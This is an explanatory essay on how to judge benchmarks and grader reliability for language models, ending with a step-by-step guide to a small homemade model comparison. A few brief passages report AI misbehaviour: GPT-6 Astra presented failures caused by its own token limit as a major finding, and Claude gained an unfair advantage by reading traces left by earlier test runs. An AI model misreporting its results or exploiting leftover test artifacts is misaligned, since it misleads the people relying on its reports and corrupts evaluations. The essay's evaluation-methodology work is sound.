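Most coding benchmarks grade a solution by running tests on it. Three software engineers had reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Those faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of the full benchmark.

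The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one task, a program that draws diagrams of Python code has to be changed to take account of type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the description, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails before the tests start. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features that were not in the description. In one of these, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check fixes for three.

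Tests that check for details the task description doesn't explicitly specify favour models that have seen the original code. One task requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which isn't explicitly specified in its description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. An equally skilled model without that memory would probably have failed, so the grader's error rate differed between models.

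OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

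Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but the agent-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. Testers may overlook weak tests because people tend to investigate surprising failures but not passes.

OpenAI's explanation for many of the strict tests is that programmers wrote them to check one particular change to a project and never meant them to accept every valid solution. Someone who writes a homemade test while looking at their usual model's solution could make the same mistake, and a new model would then lose for choosing a different function name.

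### People as graders

Some work is hard to grade without someone who knows it well, so Epoch AI graded its own work tasks by hand. How well human graders agree depends on what they have to decide.

In *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers clicked through 18 web apps made by three models, without knowing which model had made which app. They marked each of 1,401 small steps, such as creating an account, as working or not working. Any two reviewers agreed on 89% to 94% of the steps they both checked.

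In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked graduate-level language researchers the broader question of which of two answers was better, with ties allowed. Two graders agreed on only 66.5% of 400 pairs, compared with about 35% expected by chance. Awuni and colleagues had already excluded a third grader who did not meet their quality criteria. One person's preference between two outputs is therefore a weak guide to what other people would prefer, though someone choosing a model for themselves may need only their own preference.

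Those graders worked blind, whereas people who run homemade tests usually know which model produced each output. *Evals Are Broken, Use Them Anyway* (Khan, 2026) describes people who choose models purely by feel and might explain their preference for Claude Opus by saying, "I like talking to her." Someone who likes a model for that reason could be more forgiving when grading its spreadsheet formulas.

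Telling a judge model whose work it is rating can change the score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ingredients from 1 to 7. Each set was labeled as the judge's own selection or another model's, and half of the labels were false. The same sets scored about 0.4 points higher with the "own" label, whether or not it was true, and all ten judges showed the effect. People may react more or less strongly to a model's name than these judges did to the labels, but hiding the name takes almost no effort.

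### Biases of judge models

Researchers have two simple ways to detect *position bias*, a preference for an answer because of where it appears. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses pairs of identical answers, so any consistent preference must come from position. The other way is to swap the order of two different answers and see whether the verdict changes.

Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in 4,656 comparisons judged by older open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. The judges named a different winner 55% of the time, and Gemma did so 79% of the time. Judges guessing at random would have named a different winner 50% of the time.

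Newer judges have largely lost this bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured how many more verdicts changed after a swap than after repeating the same prompt. The difference was at most 6 in 100 verdicts for five judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two from 2024. It was higher, up to 24 in 100, for typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns probabilities instead of text. These cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges, so they may tempt people with many outputs to grade.

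The effect of length has partly reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while all five of the 2026 judges penalised them, even when the padded answer was better. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that some judges of answers about images still strongly favour longer ones. Wordiness may therefore raise or lower a model's score, depending on the judge.

Tone and citations still affect the newer judges. On questions with a definite answer, the five 2026 judges chose the better-written response 94% to 98% of the time. After Lukassen and colleagues padded one of the responses or rewrote it in an emotional tone, the judges did so 77% to 84% of the time. Some of these changes may not have been mistakes, because the emotional versions may also have been less clear, and rejecting an answer with an invented citation is arguably sensible.

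#### Do judges prefer their own outputs?

A judge's bias towards its own model's answers is hard to measure because those answers may simply be better. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's were the weakest. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than it supported other models' answers, while the Yi judge showed no such preference for Yi's. To separate bias from answer quality, Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and compared the judges. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 7.6 points more than the other judges did, and the Yi judge favoured Yi's answers by the same margin. Across the four model families, this advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

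Chae and colleagues hid the labels and found that newer models had almost no preference for their own selections. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but the gap disappeared when the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores and adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge.

The two results may be compatible. The story ingredients were sentences from a fixed list, so the selections contained no trace of any model's writing style. In the other experiment, the judges read ordinary text, and text from their own model family was more predictable to them. Adjusting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. A preference for familiar wording could explain much of the bias, and it would also affect a judge that can't identify which model wrote each text.

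### Grading the same output again

In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* (2026), Dan Luu examined Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark that grades whether a solution is "tasteful". Luu had a coding agent repeat the grading ten times for each condition under which the benchmark had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. According to the agent, it used the same judge as the official grading, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The new verdict on the same solution differed from the official one 23% of the time.

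The official verdict differed from the typical result of the regradings in a similar share of cases, 21%. If the typical result is correct, the official verdict was wrong in those cases.

The judge was much more consistent on narrower questions. Its verdict flipped 32% of the time on a solution's relative taste but only 3% of the time on a rubric written for the task. Changing the judge had an even larger effect. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded the same solutions, it counted fewer than half as many as tasteful for both models. Luu doesn't claim to know which judge was more accurate.

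The benchmark also fails any solution at least twice as long as a reference solution. For one bug, the reference replaces a single line, which the benchmark counts as two lines (a deletion and an addition), so a solution can have at most three. Claude Opus 4.7 made what appears to be the same change but spread it over several lines for readability, and failed. Luu doesn't program in Elixir, the language used, but the two versions contain the same operations in the same order. On another task, GLM-5.2 passed with 121 lines against a reference of 61, and would have failed with one more.

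#### Why Vibe Code Bench was steadier

Tran and colleagues separated grading noise from variation in the models' work. For each of six app descriptions, they had three models build five versions, and graded each version once. They also took one finished app per model and description and graded it five times. They then calculated how much of the combined variance came from regrading:

| Model that built the apps | Share of variance from regrading |
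|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.5% |

These shares are probably a little low, because the scores of the five versions also contained grading noise. Even so, most of the variation for all three models came from building a different app each time, so more runs would have helped more than better grading.

The benchmarks give the judge different questions and combine its verdicts differently. Senior SWE-Bench turns a subjective rating of quality into a pass or a fail, so a small change in a rating near the cutoff can reverse the result. If a judge's rating of the same solution typically varies by half a point, a solution whose average rating is exactly at the cutoff will pass half the time, while one that averages a full point higher will fail only about 2% of the time.

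Vibe Code Bench also has a cutoff, but applies it to a list of concrete checks. The judge works through a sequence of about ten steps in the app, and the sequence passes if at least 90% of them succeed. Suppose an app works perfectly and the judge wrongly fails each step 2% of the time. If all ten steps had to pass, the app would fail the sequence 18% of the time. Allowing one failed step reduces this to less than 2%. The app's score is the average over about ten sequences, so misjudging one sequence changes the score by about ten points instead of deciding the whole result.

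Averaging doesn't correct a judge that is consistently wrong. Tran and colleagues compared four judge models with human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they chose for the benchmark, agreed with the reviewers on 86% of steps, while GPT-5.2 agreed on 36%. Since every step was either a pass or a fail, reversing all of GPT-5.2's verdicts would have raised its agreement to 64%. GPT-5.2 also built some of the better apps in the same study, so a model that does a task well may still grade it badly.

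### Correcting a score with a hand-graded sample

A tester who knows how often a grader is wrong can estimate the true score without regrading everything. They take a random sample of the answers the grader accepted and another of those it rejected, then grade both by hand:

corrected score = accepted share × fraction of accepted answers that are right + rejected share × fraction of rejected answers that are right

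Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 tasks, and the grader accepts 60 of A's answers and 62 of B's. The tester checks 20 accepted and 20 rejected answers from each model. All the accepted answers checked are right, but five of the rejected answers checked from A and two from B are also right.

A: 60% × 1 + 40% × 5/20 = 70%

B: 62% × 1 + 38% × 2/20 = 65.8%

A now leads, as it did in the earlier example before the grader's unequal errors reversed the order. The correction works only because each model's error rate is estimated from its own sample. Pooling the rejected answers would give both models an error rate of 7 in 40, and B would still lead, 68.7% to 67%.

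Here, checking only 20 rejected answers per model adds a margin of error of about nine points to A's corrected lead of 4.2 points. Checking all 78 rejected answers would remove that uncertainty and may take an afternoon. The accepted answers need checking too. If a sample of 20 contains no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 16%, by the Wilson interval.

The correction also assumes that the hand grades are right. That is reasonable for checking whether a button works, but much less so for judging which of two essays is better, since even trained graders working blind disagreed on a third of such comparisons.

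## Whether results on one task predict results on others

The result describes only one task, even if a tester runs it many times, tries several wordings and grades every output correctly. Researchers compare how different benchmarks rank the same models to find out whether the model that does best on one task will usually do best on others.

### How well benchmarks agree

The best evidence for trusting a single test comes from Epoch AI, which compared the rankings of models on 15 benchmarks (it also gives the number as 17). It used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and looks only at the order of the models:

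rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. As before, a correlation of 1 means the orders are the same, and unrelated orders give about 0. Suppose five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one benchmark and B, A, C, E, D on another. Four models each move by one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

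Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model that ranked high in maths usually ranked high in coding too.

Someone choosing between two models wants to know how often two benchmarks would agree on the better one. If the models' scores on the two benchmarks jointly follow a bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution), the rank correlation ρ gives the answer:

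r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

chance of the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If two benchmarks have a rank correlation of 0.73, the ordinary correlation between their scores (r) is 0.75, and they put a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is 80% for benchmarks in the same category and 75% for benchmarks in different ones. These percentages are approximate because they assume that scores follow a bell curve, which real scores don't do exactly, especially when many of them are close to 100%.

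### One large factor and a small one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for patterns across many benchmarks. With only two benchmarks, each model is a point on a graph, with its score on one benchmark on the horizontal axis and its score on the other on the vertical axis. If good models do well on both, the points form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the cloud's long axis, and a model's position along it serves as a single overall score. The second component is at right angles to the first and shows which models do better on one benchmark than their overall score would predict. The method works the same way with dozens of benchmarks, but in more dimensions.

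In Epoch AI's data, the first principal component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Every benchmark had a positive weight of roughly similar size in it, so it can reasonably be called general capability. The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced maths. Five Claude models scored highest and five OpenAI models scored lowest. The remaining components looked like noise.

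If one general ability explains about half of the variation, a single good test should reveal a lot about a model. The other half lies outside the first component and may not all be noise. Principal components capture patterns that several benchmarks share, so a strength that shows up on only one benchmark, such as editing legal contracts, would be hard to tell apart from noise in this analysis.

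The data also had gaps, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI filled them using scores from the five most similar models, which may make models look more uniform than they are.

The essay gives two possible reasons why one component explains so much. In what it calls the "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. An odd private task could be a decent guide to other work in the deep world, but it would be a poor one in the contingent world, because a developer might have trained the model for ordinary office work and never for anything like that task.

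Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. It suggests testing whether results still follow general capability on an unusual benchmark that no model has seen. Many homemade benchmarks are meant to be unusual in this way, so the correlations between well-known benchmarks may not apply to them.

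### Why close rivals are harder to rank

The 77% applies to two models picked at random from the data, and some of those models were released years apart. Epoch AI's results for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task an agent can complete, range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two correctly. People who make homemade benchmarks usually compare models released a few months apart. Fiction.liveBench, another of the benchmarks, covers only models released since December 2024, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks might disagree more about models released so close together.

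A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a score is the sum of the model's general ability and a strength or weakness specific to that benchmark. For the correlation to be 0.75, general ability must account for 75% of the variance in scores. Now suppose the buyer considers only models with more similar general ability, while their specific strengths vary as much as before.

| Spread of general ability among the candidates | Correlation between two benchmarks | Chance that both give the same order |
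|---|---|---|
| As in the full data | 0.75 | 77% |
| Half as wide | 0.42 | 64% |
| A third as wide | 0.25 | 58% |
| None | 0 | 50% |

If close rivals also have similar specific strengths, agreement will fall less than this. Even so, two benchmarks could rank six years of models similarly but hardly agree on this month's releases.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the dominant factor in results from a public leaderboard of open models appeared to be largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models are better at most things, so any collection of small and large models will produce high correlations between benchmarks. Those correlations are of little use to a buyer choosing between several companies' largest models.

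Epoch AI also warns that its correlations are based on few observations. It included only benchmarks where every pair had at least five models in common. Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Many pairs shared more than five models, and the median across all pairs is less affected by chance than any single correlation, but the correlation between two particular benchmarks can be far from the true value.

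The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, shows how close today's rival models are. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, a gap equal to about seven weeks of progress. The index isn't precise enough to confirm a two-point gap. The 90% interval for OpenAI's older model o3 was about three points wide, and by late October *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 166.

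### From whole benchmarks to single tasks

All these correlations compare whole benchmarks, many of which average scores across a hundred or more tasks. Without that averaging, a single task's score is noisier, so it predicts other results less well.

Psychologists have a formula for this, because they face the same problem when they shorten a questionnaire. A test's *reliability* is the correlation between scores on it and scores on another, equally good set of questions. If a test of n tasks has reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of one task:

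reliability of one task = R / (n − (n − 1)R)

If a benchmark of 100 tasks has a reliability of 0.9, which is high, this formula gives a correlation of only about 0.08 between any two of its tasks. If scores on the whole benchmark correlate at 0.75 with scores on another benchmark, results on one task correlate with scores on that other benchmark at about 0.23. The reliability of 0.9 is an invented figure, but any plausible value leads to a large drop. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly even though no single task from either would be much use for predicting scores on the other.

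A six-hour project with a detailed score gives more evidence than this calculation assumes, but the parts of one project, like near-copies of one task, are not independent.

### When rankings carry over

In the 2010s, a model's rank on one image dataset predicted its rank on others surprisingly well. Moritz Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes how researchers competed to classify the photographs in a dataset called ImageNet, but often developed their methods on CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in only ten classes. Later checks showed that popular models ranked in largely the same order on both. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the order was the same again.

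The accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets, so Hardt regards rankings rather than scores as the main scientific product of benchmarks. That seems good for homemade benchmarks, whose owners mostly want a ranking.

But those experiments gave every model the same training data. Language models are trained on huge, different and mostly undisclosed collections of text, and some of these will contain more material like the test than others. Hardt compares this with an exam in which the weaker student has crammed harder. He proposes training each model further on the same examples of the task before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. Someone with a homemade test usually can't do that, because many providers of commercial models don't allow it and it takes far more effort than writing a prompt.

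If a developer has trained its model on tax forms more heavily than its competitors have, that model may be the better choice for a buyer who needs help with tax forms, but this doesn't show that it is better at other tasks. Popular demonstrations such as the Minecraft clone are particularly risky to generalize from, because developers can see that people judge new models by them and have a motive to prepare for them.

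Hardt's second reason for doubt concerns how people combine tasks into one ranking. If they average ranks, adding a weak model can change which of the strong ones comes first. Suppose A beats B on three tasks and loses on two, so A has the better average rank. Then a third model, C, is added, which comes last on the three tasks A won but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's ranks become 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, an average of 1.8. B's are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.6, so B now leads although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this problem, but the tester still has to decide how much each task should count.

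### Rivals that trade places

Models with similar overall scores change order from one kind of work to another. GPT-6 Astra, which led by two points overall in Lee's comparison, also set a record on the maths version of the index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version. These gaps are small enough that chance may have played a part, but Astra's overall lead was no reason for a programmer to prefer it.

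A larger reversal involves DeepSWE, a coding benchmark (not DeepSWE-preview, the model in the repeated-run experiments). Dan Luu compared its results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*. Each model attempted each of 113 tasks four times. GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Opus 54%. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks and Opus on 22, and they tied on 34. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, so GPT-5.5's lead is almost certainly not luck.

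Based on these counts, someone who tested both models on one of the 113 tasks, picked at random, would have seen GPT-5.5 win 50% of the time, Opus win 19% of the time, and a tie otherwise. Opus, which had the lower overall score, would have won 28% of the time when there was a winner. These figures assume four runs per model and a task from the same benchmark. With 11 random tasks, Opus would have won more tasks than GPT-5.5 only about 6% of the time.

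Luu still considers the result worthless as a guide to which model to use. Judging by their names, few or none of the tasks were related to Luu's own work. Only four of the 79 tasks with a winner were in Rust, which Luu often uses coding agents for. The rest were in languages where Luu either doesn't use agents or uses them only for problems so easy that any model can solve them. One of the four Rust tasks vaguely resembled something Luu had done in the past year.

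Other benchmarks give Luu's doubts some support:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Programming | GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 13 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash by about 26, and is roughly level with Claude Fable 5 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis | Fable 5 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3%, GPT-5.5 6.3% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Office tasks in business software | Fable 5 51%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 50%, GPT-5.5 47% |

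The second row comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which measures how often human evaluators judge a model's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The gap between Opus and GPT-5.5 is about five projects out of 240 and could be chance, but Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 is much too large to be chance. The third row comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), where the three-point gap between Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 may also be chance. Even so, GPT-5.5's large lead in programming did not carry over to office work.

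These three benchmarks cover different kinds of work, but two coding benchmarks can also disagree. Senior SWE-Bench ranks Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.6, even though GPT-5.6's predecessor clearly beat Opus on DeepSWE. Two of Luu's tests disagree in the same way, with one roughly matching Senior SWE-Bench and the other DeepSWE.

DeepSWE probably still has some value. If Luu knew nothing else about two models, a 13-point gap on 113 unrelated programming tasks would be weak evidence about which was better at Rust, because abilities correlate across tasks. The gap would be stronger evidence if one model were several years older. For two leading models, results on a few tasks from Luu's own work could easily be more useful evidence than the gap.

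### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A task that every model solves, or every model fails, can't affect their ranking. Suppose models A and B attempt 100 tasks. Both solve 85 and both fail five. A solves seven of the remaining ten and B solves the other three, so A wins by 92 to 88. Only those ten tasks decided the winner. If most of them happen to involve reading charts, the ranking mainly reflects how well the models read charts, even if the test's owner meant to measure something else.

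As models improve, the tasks that separate them become fewer and odder. For decades, researchers compared image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The best accuracy is now about 99.87%, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), or 13 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Two classifiers at that level differ mainly in how they read a few badly written digits.

Language models reach this point much faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns unfamiliar games, and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. A later model can't do noticeably better on any of them. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning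 more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A favourite problem that separates models well may therefore stop doing so within months.

Kryukov and Petrov (2026) test models on 21 tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, running each task three times. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 tied for first place with 58 successes in 63 runs, and Claude Fable 5 had 57. Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, so a single task accounts for three of its five failures. If that task is faulty, only two failures would be left to fix. The tasks that strong models still fail are also more likely to be faulty, because a model that can solve every sound task will still fail one with a wrong answer key.

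The Rails test can still help someone choose a model. Its 63 runs cost a total of $75 with Fable 5.1, $120 with Opus 5 and $146 with Fable 5, and Fable 5.1 was also the fastest. When every candidate can do the work, price and speed may be the right things to compare.

Very hard tests have the opposite problem. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents attempt 50 professional tax assignments and pass one if they satisfy at least 95% of its grading criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, followed by Fable 5.1 with 9.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%, and, further down, GPT-6 Astra with 4.8%. The gap between first and third equals less than one assignment. These scores are good evidence that none of the models should do a client's taxes unsupervised, but little evidence of which of the top three is best. The share of criteria each model satisfied would probably separate them better than the share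 of assignments it passed.

When a single-task benchmark no longer separates the models, its owner can replace the task with one that only some of them can solve. But a task chosen to separate models may not be typical of the owner's work, since few people spend most of their time on tasks that the best models solve about half the time.

### What a test measures

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly and have to infer them from answers to questions. Kearns applies it to language models, arguing that people ultimately care whether a model can do the mathematics involved in, say, filing taxes or teaching children, not how it scores on a set of maths questions.

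One check is whether a test's scores correlate more strongly with other tests of the same ability than with tests of different abilities. Epoch AI found a strong correlation between benchmarks in the same category (0.79), but the correlation between benchmarks in different categories was almost as strong (0.68). Across a wide range of models, a coding benchmark therefore predicts maths results nearly as well as it predicts other coding results. It may be measuring general capability, model size or release date more than anything specific to programming.

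DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench are both supposed to test software engineering, yet they rank leading models from the same two companies in different orders. Some of this disagreement may be noise or grading error, since Senior SWE-Bench ran each condition once and its judge often gives different verdicts on the same solution. It may also arise partly because "software engineering" covers different skills. One benchmark mostly tests whether the code works, while the other also grades whether it is short and tasteful, and one model could easily be better at the first and worse at the second.

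People who write homemade tests seldom write down what they are measuring. A request for a 3D Rubik's Cube in a web page tests knowledge of a graphics library, spatial reasoning and a sense of what looks good. A model that lacks any one of these may fail the test but still be excellent at repairing a payroll program. Reporting that the model "can't draw a rotating cube in one attempt" stays close to the evidence, but calling it "bad at coding" goes far beyond it.

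Results on tests of professional work depend on which professions the tests cover. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design, biology and software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable and excluded others, such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they called it bad at software engineering, so a software company that read only the overall ranking could have chosen the wrong model.

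### When the index and the work disagree

Besides calculating correlations, Epoch AI has tested models directly on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first full round, published in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Graders judged the work by the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee's. A score of 100% meant that the organisation could hand the task over to the model.

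Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% but could fail in different ways. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. Fable was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but still drew a cluttered chart, while a human designer's version was clean. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgment.

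In November, Hong reported that two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 65% and 82%, although they were nearly tied on Epoch AI's index. Someone at Epoch AI who chose by the index would have seen little reason to prefer either model and missed a 17-point difference on the work they needed done. If they had chosen by GDPx, they would have picked Astra, the lower-scoring model on that work.

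The 17-point gap calls for some caution. With only 11 tasks, as in the October round, each task counts for about nine points of the average, so two tasks on which the models scored very differently could produce a gap of that size. The result also comes from one research organisation, and a law firm might find the reverse. But Hong's tasks came from Epoch AI's own work, and people who knew that work graded them by hand, so they are better evidence for Epoch AI's choice of model than an index built from other people's benchmarks.

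This argument strongly supports testing models on one's own work, but it doesn't support relying on a single task. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data center. But on research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. A manager who had tried only the data center task might have assigned a model research it couldn't do well.

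## How to build and check a small test before ranking models with it

Suppose an online furniture shop receives 200 warranty claims a week. A language model reads each customer's email and order record, decides whether to repair, replace, refund or reject, fills in a claim record and drafts a reply. The shop uses model A, and the claims manager wants to know whether to switch to a newer model, B. She plans to give both models the same 40 claims, five times each, which makes 400 runs in total. The same steps suit any small comparison.

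### Decide what difference would matter

The manager first defines success. A run succeeds if the decision and the amount are right and her staff could send the reply unchanged.

She then works out how much better B has to be. Her staff spend ten minutes on each failed claim. Switching would take about 60 hours of work, mostly on the software that connects the model to the shop's records, and she wants to save that much staff time within 12 weeks. B therefore has to save five hours a week, which means 30 fewer failures in 200 claims, or a failure rate 15 percentage points lower.

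Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends writing this number down before seeing any results, so that nobody can later redefine a win to fit the score. The manager also writes down what would rule out B regardless of its score, such as promising refunds that the shop's policy forbids.

### Draw the tasks from real records

The shop has records of 800 claims from the past four weeks. The manager picks 40 at random and removes the customers' personal details.

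It would be easier to use the claims that model A got wrong, since her staff have already complained about them, but that would be a bad way to compare it with another model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is good advice for its intended readers, who want to find and fix the weaknesses of an agent they are building.

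Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance of success on every claim. The manager collects 40 claims that A failed and gives them to B, which succeeds on about 20. If she counts A's old failures as its results, A scores 0% and B scores about 50%.

Rerunning A on those claims would fix the problem in this case, because its failures were pure luck. Real failures are usually part luck and part weakness. If A's success rates on different claims are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it will succeed on only a third of the claims it failed the first time. A rival that is just as good overall, but weak on different claims, will still succeed on half of them. The rival therefore leads by 17 points even after the manager reruns both models.

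A random sample avoids this bias and also includes claims the shop should reject. A test made only of valid claims would reward a model that approves everything. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested web search in its chatbot, and had to include questions the model should answer from memory as well as ones it should look up.

A random sample can miss rare but important cases. If 5% of claims involve an injury, a sample of 40 has a 13% chance of containing none. The manager also tests ten injury claims and reports those results separately, because mixing them into the 40 would give injury claims far more weight than they have in a normal week.

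She also sets aside 25 other claims for trying out prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) warns against adjusting a prompt on the same tasks that produce the final score, calling this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Splitting only 40 claims that way would leave about ten for the score. A shop with hundreds of old claims can use more of them.

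### Test the tasks before testing the models

Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts, working separately, would agree on whether an answer passes. The manager and a colleague each decide all 40 claims and disagree on three because the policy doesn't say whether scratches count as damage. Dropping those claims would make the test easier than the real job, so she adds the missing rule to the policy that both models receive.

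She then runs the grader on two answers to each claim, a known good one that must pass and an empty one that must fail. A pass for the good answer shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts a correct answer. For claims that the shop should reject, her grader checks only that the claim record contains no refund, so a model that does nothing would pass. She changes the grader to require a recorded rejection and a reply.

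Such faults can change a score substantially. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found unclear tasks, results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991. After those problems were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

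Some faults also favour one model over another. The evaluation group METR found that in some of its tasks, agents were told to reach a certain score but had to exceed it to pass. Models that followed the instruction, including Claude, did worse than models that ignored it.

A task that neither model solves is also worth rechecking. If each model could solve it 30% of the time, all ten runs would fail only about 3% of the time. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in all of many runs, the task is usually broken.

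### Fix the setup and vary the wording

The manager records the exact version of each model, the company that hosts it, the effort level, the temperature, the time and token limits, and the versions of the harness and grader. If a provider doesn't offer a fixed version, Jarmak recommends recording the dates of the test. The manager sets each model to the effort level she would pay for in daily use.

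She runs A and B on the same days, alternating between them, and never reuses A's old scores. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the shop's records. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading traces that earlier runs had left.

Both models must also receive each claim in the same form. Jarmak rejected one of her planned comparisons because one system would have received an altered copy of the code and the other the original. The tasks had the same names, but subtracting one score from the other would no longer have removed the effect of task difficulty.

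Since wording can change a ranking, the manager writes five versions of the instructions and uses a different one in each of the five runs, giving A and B the same version each time. She developed her current prompt on A, which gives A an advantage, but using that prompt in only one run keeps the advantage small. This needs no extra runs, but when a model gets a claim right in one run and wrong in the next, she can't tell whether the cause was wording or luck.

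Jarmak cites an experiment by Bouthillier and colleagues that supports varying such details. They varied many incidental choices at random and averaged the results. The average came close to the estimate from controlling each choice and took about 51 times less computing. If the manager wanted to know which model is better with a prompt tuned for it, she would instead spend equal time tuning a prompt for each model on the 25 spare claims, then use only those two prompts in the test.

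Before starting the 400 runs of the full test, she tries three of the spare claims from beginning to end. These six runs can reveal problems such as a missing file or a token limit that cuts off every reply.

### Grade without knowing which model is which

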